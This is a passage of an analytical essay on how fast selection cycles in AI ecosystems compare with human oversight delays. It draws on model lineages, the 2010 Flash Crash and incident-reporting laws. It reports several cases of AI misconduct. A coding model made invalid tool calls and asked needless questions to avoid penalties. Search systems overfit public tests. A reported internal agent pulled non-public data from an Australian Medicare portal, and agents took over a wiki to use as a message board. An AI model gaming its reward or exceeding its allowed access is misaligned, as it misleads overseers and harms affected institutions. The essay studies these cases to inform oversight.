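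This makes it hard to say how long a cycle in a registry lasts. If a cycle is the time between edits, a variant that doubles relative to its rivals in each cycle takes over in about eight months. The same takeover lasts about eight years if a cycle is the time it takes for new listings to equal the number of existing ones. The second definition seems better for the imaginary coding service's registry, because a tool spreads there when developers make new tools from it, not when its author revises it.

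Components can also disappear without anyone choosing against them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked servers that offer tools to language models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, a drop they attribute mainly to failed deployments and compatibility problems. In a separate set of 515 servers with published histories, developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. Such high turnover may favour tools whose owners keep them running, rather than tools that seek more use.

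Frontier models are replaced more slowly than most of the examples above. Jackson and colleagues, describing Tab, contrast its cycle with the named releases that most other providers make every few months. The interval can be shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Old models may stay in use long after a successor appears. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers. Models released in 2019 reached their peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to peak fell by 27% and the period of heavy use by 23%. The calculation excludes models whose use is still rising, which biases the recent sample towards models that peaked quickly, but the result held when Trišović included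 only models above a minimum age.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, provides the best evidence on how released models descend from one another. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, training it further for a narrower purpose, and many record which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations, though most branches are much shorter. If a chain that deep grew entirely between March 2022, when the site began recording creation dates, and the study's July 2025 snapshot, each generation took about a month on average.

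The researchers compared models by their metadata, which are labels such as a model's task, languages and licence. They turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, giving rare terms more weight than common ones, and measured how closely the lists matched. As expected, models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

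Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a label has two possible values and each child independently changes it with probability *u*. Parent and child then match with probability 1 − *u*, and two siblings match with probability (1 − *u*)² + *u*². Siblings match more often than parent and child only when *u* exceeds one half. So for at least some labels, or in some families, most children must be changing in the same way.

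Individual traits show the same pattern. Licences changed in about 15% of the recorded cases of descent, and Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order that accounts for 84% of those changes. Licences drifted from restrictive and commercial towards permissive, in some cases possibly in breach of the parent's terms. Language support drifted from many languages to English only. A child's model card, the page that describes the model, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

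These changes are fast and directed, but they occur between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term in Price's equation. They do not show that permissively licensed models leave more descendants. The study also did not compare the models' weights or behaviour. If the same training software fills in every child's labels, siblings' labels will look alike even when the models behave differently.

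Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to study how a major new ability spreads, focusing on vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text models, only 50 (0.218%) produced a vision-language model. Among fine-tuned vision-language models, 94.5% had a vision-language parent. About 60% of all vision-language models had no recorded parent. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few first arrivals shape a whole later population. Here, a single model was the parent in 28% of the recorded fine-tunings from one vision-language model to another.

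The first vision-language model in a family appeared between one month and about 26 months after the family's first text model. Many quick rounds of fine-tuning did little to shorten this gap, because adding vision usually requires new data and a new component. Cebrian warns that developers report parentage themselves and often omit it, so some models that appear to start a lineage probably have unrecorded parents. Many vision-language models also reuse a text model internally. The figures are therefore more reliable as evidence that routine fine-tuning seldom adds vision than as a count of models with independent origins.

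### What slows a cycle

Producing a variant often takes little time compared with testing it. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) describes a search for new network designs in which each candidate needed about 21 hours of training on one graphics processor, 20 of them for a single benchmark. Testing 151 candidates took 3,171 processor-hours. More processors allow more candidates to be tested at once, but each still takes most of a day. In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), which searches for solutions to mathematical problems, running the candidates also takes up most of the total time, which is about 10 hours for one problem and 40 for another.

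Engineers can shorten a test by making it less accurate. *ImprovEvolve* uses quick trials during the search and longer ones for final validation. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) found that testing was typically the bottleneck in their search for radio algorithms. More accurate simulations took longer, so there was time for fewer generations.

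Noise increases the number of jobs needed to compare two versions of a tool. Suppose a tool succeeds on half of its jobs and a new version succeeds on 51.5%, a relative improvement of 3%. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference *d* from a success rate *p* requires about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² jobs per version, which here is nearly 18,000. A difference half as large would require four times as many. A service with Tab's traffic could collect such a sample in seconds, but a little-used tool might never collect it. Uncontrolled selection doesn't require a sample, because a version that developers copy 3% more often tends to spread even if nobody could have measured the advantage.

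Noise can mislead researchers about which search method works. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on five tasks, varying the number of starting points and cycles. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single starting point was the best with forty.

Some outcomes take time. A company can learn within seconds whether a user clicked a button, but not whether the user will still be a customer next year. It can speed up the test by replacing users with language models that imitate them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the company must then assume that the simulated clicks predict real clicks and that real clicks predict the long-term result. The second assumption is already hard to justify in experiments with people.

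### Fast selection on a poor measure

Selecting on something quick to measure shortens the cycle, but the score may improve more than the component does. A component's score can be written as *v* + *e*, where *v* is what its users want and *e* is everything else that raises the score. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, choosing high scorers improves *v* by only a fraction of the gain in the score. That fraction is the variance of *v* divided by the variance of the whole score, so if *v* and *e* have equal variances, *v* improves by half as much as the score. The fraction falls as the search uses up the easy improvements in *v*, because the remaining candidates differ mainly in *e*.

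A faster cycle does not change this fraction, but it lets selection go further before anyone sees the real outcome. If cycles are hourly and the outcome takes a month to appear, about 720 rounds pass first. That is nearly enough for a trait with a 3% advantage on the measure to take over a population of 100,000, whether or not the trait helps users.

Pelleriti and colleagues saw part of this gap in programming contests. They took programs whose scores had improved on the public tests and scored them again on private ones. Two of the four search systems had overfitted to peculiarities of the public tests on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. Aït Aoudia and colleagues prevent their system from editing its own scoring program, but a candidate could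 still exploit whatever the score leaves out.

The problem also occurs with live users, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two cases from Cursor's coding model, Composer. A full training cycle for Composer can take about five hours. The model calls tools to read files and run commands, and the team at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because it then avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply.

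Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will object. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which a programmer notices at once, but less convincing for a clarifying question, which may seem polite. The team caught that problem through monitoring and then changed the reward. The five-hour cycle could spread the correction as well as the habit, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

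## Can human oversight react in time?

Before Cursor's engineers could stop Composer asking needless questions, they had to notice the habit, trace it to the reward, choose a different reward and train the model on it. Most corrections go through the same stages of detection, diagnosis, decision and deployment, and the total time these take is the oversight delay. A three-day delay is short for a company that releases a model every two months but long for a registry where tools spread by the hour, so the delay has to be compared with the cycle time. Dividing the delay by the cycle time gives the number of selection cycles that pass before the correction takes effect.

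### Counting uncorrected cycles

Suppose a harmful variant of a tool starts at 1% of use, so its odds against all the other versions are 1 to 99. If the odds grow by 10% per cycle, they reach 1.1^*n*/99 after *n* cycles. Suppose also that the company takes 72 hours to correct the problem. With daily cycles, *n* is 3 and the variant reaches only about 1.3% of use. With hourly cycles, *n* is 72, the odds grow about 956-fold, and the variant reaches about 91% of use.

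| Cycle time | Cycles in 72 hours | Share after 72 hours | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 | 1.3% | 25 days | 48 days |
| Five hours | 14.4 | 3.8% | 5 days | 10 days |
| One hour | 72 | 91% | 25 hours | 48 hours |

The formula depends only on the ratio of delay to cycle time, so halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the cycle time. Either change would limit the hourly variant to 24%. Saving an hour on deploying the fix also helps as much as saving an hour on detection.

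Like the takeover formula, the calculation assumes a constant advantage and no early bad luck. In practice, users may start to complain, or everyone willing to switch to the variant may already have done so. The fix also has to work everywhere at once.

A further assumption is that the delay doesn't depend on how common the variant is, although a common problem is easier to notice than a rare one. Suppose monitoring detects the variant when it reaches 5%, after about 17 cycles, and the remaining stages take 24 hours. By the time the fix arrives, the variant has reached 5.5% with daily cycles and 34% with hourly cycles. Shorter cycles make this kind of monitoring detect the variant sooner, but they don't speed up meetings and approvals.

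The model fails altogether in two common situations. First, developers often push an update to every user at once, so any flaw reaches everyone immediately, and the delay in responding affects only how long they are exposed. Second, some harms don't need to spread. For example, an agent that breaks into a hospital's records does damage even if no other copy ever does the same.

### The Flash Crash

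Financial markets are the best-documented precedent for processes that move faster than their supervisors can react. Trades are not selection cycles, so this precedent is relevant to reaction time but has little bearing on evolution. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the most famous case in their joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

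At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already down, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The E-Mini's price had fallen by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

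At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and some buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling because the pause covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. A circuit breaker for the whole stock market had existed since 1988, but it did not trigger. Under its rules, a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading only if it happened before 2:30, and the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest.

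Nobody diagnosed the crash in those five seconds. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May, the full findings to 30 September and an advisory committee's recommendations to 18 February 2011. The full diagnosis therefore took 147 days, but regulators added new safeguards before it was finished. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), told a Senate committee that the agency was already working with the exchanges on a pause for individual stocks while it tried to understand the causes. The SEC approved the rule in June. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that a 10% move within five minutes would now stop trading in a stock for five minutes on every American market. When the full findings came out, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) said in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC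 Chairman Gensler* that the findings reaffirmed the importance of steps already taken.

In 2013 the exchanges began replacing that rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent average and pause the stock if its price stays at the edge of the band. They also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Falls of that size stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020.

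These brakes work at machine speed because people made the slow decisions beforehand. Exchanges and regulators spent months or years choosing what to measure, where to set the threshold and how long to wait. On the day, a computer only had to take the measurement and trigger the halt.

The weakness of automatic trading pauses is that somebody has to foresee roughly what will go wrong. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if a major news event were moving prices. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it had closed the market twice. Many traders blamed the breaker itself, because people rushed to sell before it could halt trading. A pause at the exchange also may not protect a firm from its own software. In 2012,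 software at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm over $400 million in about 45 minutes.

A similar brake for the imaginary coding service might freeze the registry's ranking whenever average calls per job rise by 20% in a day. That would catch a sudden surge but miss a rise of 1% a day, which doubles the number of calls in ten weeks. Markets also have a great advantage because price is a single public number that updates constantly. Nobody has an equivalent for many kinds of harmful behaviour in an AI ecosystem.

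### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI used an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

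| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office has learned of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

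Most of the delay came before OpenAI detected the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July. Without this other failure, the breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The company had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The SEC and CFTC had published preliminary findings within 12 days. OpenAI's email then sat for almost 36 hours in a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. Agency staff first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, a week after confirming the flaw. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised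 for both the access and the handling of it.

Even after the government revealed the breach, which Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, researchers questioned whether the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, described archived code in which the portal directed visitors to an address that required no login. But OpenAI's email, which became public a few days later, described the model making the server carry out instructions, reading program files and creating a small test file, which sounds like more than following a link. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders had no good way to settle the matter.

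At Composer's five-hour training cycle, 54 days would allow about 260 cycles. That is more than five times as many as the variant in the worked example needs to reach half of use. The breach was a single episode, and the published timeline contains no evidence that training spread the behaviour, so the comparison only indicates how far such behaviour could have spread before anyone looked.

Other cases from the same year also took weeks or months to become public. Nolan (2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that took over a wiki and used it as a message board. In mid-September the company disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them, according to Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.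 Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*) noted that two rated "critical" had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. These are the cases OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they can't show the industry's typical delay.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. If investigators closed a hundred a day, they would need more than six months to close 20,000.

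### A reporting deadline is not a reaction time

Two American states now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the government. The Paypers, a payments news site, compares them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers of frontier models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

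New York's 72-hour deadline and the 15-day deadline both start only when the developer learns of the incident. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 72 hours of 12 August, it would have had to send its email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day deadline would have brought the email forward by 14 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. A strict deadline might even give a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring.

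The deadline also ends when the report arrives, which may be well before anyone fixes the problem, so it doesn't put an upper limit on the oversight delay. A regulator can't retrain the model and may not control the affected system either. California's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the Medicare breach. Reports can still warn other possible victims and show regulators which incidents recur.

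Australia had no such deadline. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method, and asked the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which worked poorly for an unfamiliar kind of incident. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

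### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI can greatly speed up detection, but in software security the other stages haven't kept up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The eventual share should be higher, because some of the reports were recent and a ledger can lag behind repairs, but the backlog of unfixed flaws is still large.

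In a queue like this, finding flaws faster can lengthen the delay for each one. If a search finds *a* flaws a day and maintainers can repair only *b*, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *b*)*t*, and a new flaw waits (*a* − *b*)*t*/*b* days. With 100 found and 20 repaired each day, the wait after 30 days is 120 days. If better tools double the number found and the maintainers work at the same pace, the wait is 270 days.

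Maintainers don't have to fix flaws in order, and most flaws never matter much. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November, and that attackers were exploiting a steady share of about 1.4%. Maintainers who could identify the dangerous flaws in advance would need to fix only about one in seventy. But attackers choose which flaws to exploit later, and they can read the same list of recorded flaws.

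Repair can also speed up when one organisation controls the code, the engineers and the updates. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Language models can write patches for these projects, but a maintainer still has to check that each patch doesn't break anything, and users have to install it.

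The coding service would face the same difficulty if it bought a very good monitor for its registry. The monitor might flag 500 suspicious tools overnight, but the company would still have to find out which of them were increasing the number of calls, and most of the tools' developers would work elsewhere.

### Choosing the cycle time

People can also choose the cycle time instead of accepting it as given. A company can set up a release gate that no new version passes without approval. Behind the gate, an automated search may run thousands of cycles in a week without any of the failures reaching a customer. If the company releases six versions a year and reviews each for two weeks, the review takes about a quarter of each release cycle. On this view, the speed of the machines hardly matters because people need to react only at the gate, just as a dog breeder has to decide which puppies to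 breed from but doesn't have to keep up with cell division.

A gate also keeps a new version's faults from spreading while people review it, whereas without one the harm continues until they finish. A slow review does delay the version's benefits. Reviewers can reject a version without knowing why it misbehaves, much as the Chicago exchange stopped trading without knowing who was selling. A company can also open the gate gradually. If it had held the harmful tool at 1% of use for the 72 hours in the worked example, the hourly cycle would not have changed the tool's share.

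I think this reply is right about a large part of the industry.

It fits models that a company develops privately and releases every few months. GitHub's tests of its programming assistant already work roughly this way.

Pre-release checks sometimes miss faults. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update after good results in automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the good results. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started, largely because users complained so quickly. A less visible fault could have stayed in place much longer.

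Competition pushes companies to drop pre-release reviews, and how strongly depends on where their improvements come from. A company that improves its models privately can keep working while reviewers examine the last version. A two-week review then leaves its customers two weeks behind, but the gap doesn't widen. A review slows a company more if it learns from live users, because it must release each version before it can learn from it. A 24-hour review before each release would stretch the two-hour cycle of Cursor's Tab model to 26 hours, so Cursor could update Tab only one-thirteenth as often. If a rival skipped the review, Cursor would have a strong reason to skip it too.

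The stock exchanges avoided this problem because the SEC's rule covered all of them, so none lost business to a rival by pausing. New York and California require safety frameworks and incident reports, but neither sets a minimum review time. PM&C's reviewers saw the same pressure in Australia's case and argued that regulation should create incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed.

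Automated loops inside a release are harder to oversee, because a release gate controls only the changes that pass through it. The coding service might review every new version of its planner for two weeks while the registry keeps reranking tools every hour. Agents may also rewrite their own prompts, save notes that change what they do next, or install new skills. The system around the approved model can therefore go through hundreds of cycles before the next review, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

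The Medicare breach happened before OpenAI's agent had reached a release gate. The agent was still in training and evaluation inside the company, but it could reach the internet. An agent like that needs a gate between the test environment and the outside world that checks every request. No human reviewer could do that, so the gate would need preset limits like those the exchanges use.

For loops that keep running after release, a company could freeze all changes after a fixed number of cycles, rather than on a fixed date, until somebody has reviewed them. In the worked example, a limit of 25 cycles would keep the harmful variant below 10% of use, whether those cycles took a day or a month. But the right limit depends on how fast the variant grows, which nobody knows before finding it. If its odds doubled each cycle, the limit would be three cycles. With a two-hour cycle like Tab's, somebody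 would have to review the changes every six hours.

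## What changes when members can be copied exactly?

Reviewing a version before release protects customers only if their copies match the one reviewers examined. Software developers can make matching copies at almost no cost, but companies find it very hard to reproduce a successful shop or factory.

### Why good companies do not clone themselves

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Firms show large, lasting differences in efficiency, so the best ones evidently have something worth copying. Branwen answered, much as Yudkowsky did, that corporations vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate, because they consist of people and there is no "corporate DNA" from which to build a second set. By contrast, a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing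 program, plays as well as the original.

Organisational research mostly supports this. Nelson and Winter, who compared a firm's routines to genes, also described them as truces. D'Adderio (2014) explains in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* that they meant authority and hierarchy hold together people whose interests diverge. A manual describing such a routine can't reproduce the truce.

Yet chains such as McDonald's reproduce themselves. Winter and Gabriel Szulanski found companies doing this in more than 60 industries, and described the strategy in *Replication as Strategy* (2001). A company first works out a business model by trial and error, then stabilises it and opens many similar outlets. Ideally it would copy exactly the features that make the business work. Winter and Szulanski used the term "Arrow core" for a complete and correct list of these features and of the places where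 they would succeed. Companies don't have such a list, so they copy a template that only approximates one, as Foss explains in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009).

Outlets that copy their chain's template closely seem more likely to survive. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) studied an American chain that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, the data covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed. Headquarters prescribed twelve products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. An outlet one standard deviation away from this mix was twice as likely to fail. The analysis controlled for size, growth and nearby competitors but lacked data on costs, so some departures from the template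 may still have been profitable.

Intel's "Copy Exactly!" programme goes much further. In a talk transcribed by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalled telling the 21 people at the meeting where it began that they could vote, but that the executive had 22 votes, enough to overrule them all. Intel's factories now share the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning, tiles and paint, which annoys engineers who would like to make local changes. China Daily (2006) reported that even the colour of workers' gloves had to match, and that employees spent more than a year in Oregon learning their part of a new process. Few organisations can afford this. *Getting It Right the Second Time* (Szulanski and Winter, 2002) concluded that nearly all attempts at replication fail, and advised managers to copy a working operation exactly before changing anything.

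### Copied workers, teams and managers

If people could copy workers as easily as files, a group of workers might behave much more like a single agent. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers emulations, which are programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do those people's jobs. An operator could save an emulation when it was most alert, start a copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways and use the best one as the template for the next generation. All this would be easier if the copies accepted deletion. Shulman called groups of related emulations that were willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims "superorganisms".

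Competition could produce a world of superorganisms without anyone planning it. Owners would keep adding copies until the pay for a job barely covered the cost of the hardware. A lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for computing power. Operators could also regularly restore copies to a tested state, which would keep their loyalties from changing. Shulman thought a police force of such copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

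In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai, who writes on AI strategy, argued that a company could grow far larger than companies do now if all its workers were AIs that tried to do what its chief executive intends. It would avoid nearly all the costs that come from members having different aims. Dai added that some countries might have copies of one AI run their whole economies, which would put pressure on the rest.

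Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, applied the idea to entire organisations in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he was only 25% sure that the picture was roughly right. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or duplicate a small team that had worked well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. Such a firm could copy what makes it successful, which Branwen's excellent companies cannot do. Patel did not conclude that one firm would necessarily take over the economy, because a very large firm's internal plans may stop matching what customers will pay for. Profits and losses are a slow but unbiased check on those plans.

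### From cheaper delegation to larger organisations

These predictions rest on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms exist when people could buy every service on the market. He argued that using the market has costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. A firm avoids some of these by giving employees instructions, but then it has to delegate. Employees have their own aims and know things that their managers don't, so the firm pays for supervision, bonuses and the mistakes that supervision misses. Those costs grow faster than the workforce, so at some size it becomes cheaper to buy the next piece of work than to hire someone for it.

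Suppose a firm gains *b* dollars by employing one more worker instead of buying the same work outside, and coordinating that worker with each existing colleague costs *c* dollars. The firm stops growing at about *b*/*c* workers. The cost *c* is the sum of *v*, the cost of conflicting aims, and *k*, the cost of explaining things and fitting tasks together. If the workers are copies that share the firm's aims, *v* is zero and the limit rises from *b*/(*v* + *k*) to *b*/*k*.

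How much larger the firm can become depends on the split between *v* and *k*. With *b* at $1,000, *v* at $9 and *k* at $1, copying raises the limit from 100 workers to 1,000. If *v* is $1 and *k* is $9, the limit rises only to 111. In many large companies, people mean well but cannot follow a plan that has become too complicated, which suggests that *k* may be a large share of the total. Patel expected copies to reduce *k* too, by exchanging their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other. But AI could also make markets cheaper to use, by finding suppliers and drafting contracts. If that cut *b* from $1,000 to $100, the limit in the first example would fall back to 100.

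Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, give a more formal version, with a headquarters and two local managers. In their model, λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both managers' assets together. The other quantity, α, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more when

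λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could realise 40% of the value alone, coordination would have to make their effort more than 2.2 times as productive. At 10%, a factor above 1.3 would be enough. Local ownership produces more, however, if only the local manager can hold some essential knowledge, such as what a café's regular customers like, because it gives the manager a stronger reason to acquire that knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, so that central ownership would again produce more. They predict larger firms and more concentrated industries.

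A larger firm directed by one plan is easier to predict as a single agent, so the mechanism strengthens agency in the behavioural sense. Much of that agency would be deliberate, since the owners chose the plan. It becomes emergent when the copies share a disposition that nobody chose, or when competition favours groups of copies for reasons their owners never considered, as in Shulman's argument.

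### Do copies share goals?

Copies of a language model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, but the weights alone don't determine the copies' goals. Pilgrim and colleagues' trading agents all ran on one model, yet some populations became far more accurate than others because their prompts differed. Prompts can also create conflict between copies. If a manager tells two copies of a sales agent to maximise their own sales, they will compete for the same customer. Shulman avoided this conflict by assuming that copies share the same aims, and Dai by assuming that they are loyal to the chief executive.

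Copying also doesn't make workers more loyal to the owner. If the original follows the owner's intentions imperfectly, so will every copy, and a copy that supervises another may miss mistakes it would make itself. Patel admitted that the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Copying can therefore reduce the part of the cost *v* that comes from disputes among workers, but it may not reduce the part that comes from disputes between workers and owners.

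Memory can also make copies that started with the same instructions behave differently. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift by testing whether language model agents kept to an assigned goal when they met competing ones. Over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, all the agents tended to drift further when the task required adaptation and the setting pushed them towards another goal. They seem to drift partly because models imitate patterns in their earlier text more as that text gets longer.

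Newer agents resist such pressure better. In a simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models under pressure mostly kept to their goal of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund. But when researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Such inherited drift is probably more relevant to an AI ecosystem than drift in a single agent, because components routinely read each other's notes and unfinished work. Even with unchanged weights, the coding service's planner might pick up the habit of making surplus calls from the record of an earlier job.

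Shulman's remedy was to delete each copy before its values could change and start again from the saved state. Companies can already do this with language models by clearing the context after every job, but they then lose whatever the copy learned about the customer or the code. Patel's ideal firm instead merges what its copies learn into a central model, which therefore keeps changing and needs new tests. D'Adderio saw a similar conflict over three years at an electronics company moving production of a computer server between sites. Staff were under pressure both to copy the process exactly and to improve it. They managed by keeping separate practices for the two aims and shifting the balance between them over time.

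### How closely copies behave alike

Two copies with the same weights may give different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most systems choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. The output should then be the same every time, but in commercial services it still varies.

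Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with how many people are using the service, and many of its programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

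Thinking Machines Lab gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the programs so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical.

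The fix made the system slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the original overhead at 61.5% and reports that LMSYS's own version reduced it to about 34%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another system, LLM-42, which checks and repeats only the requests that need exact results, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need them. The paper concludes that exact reproduction is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

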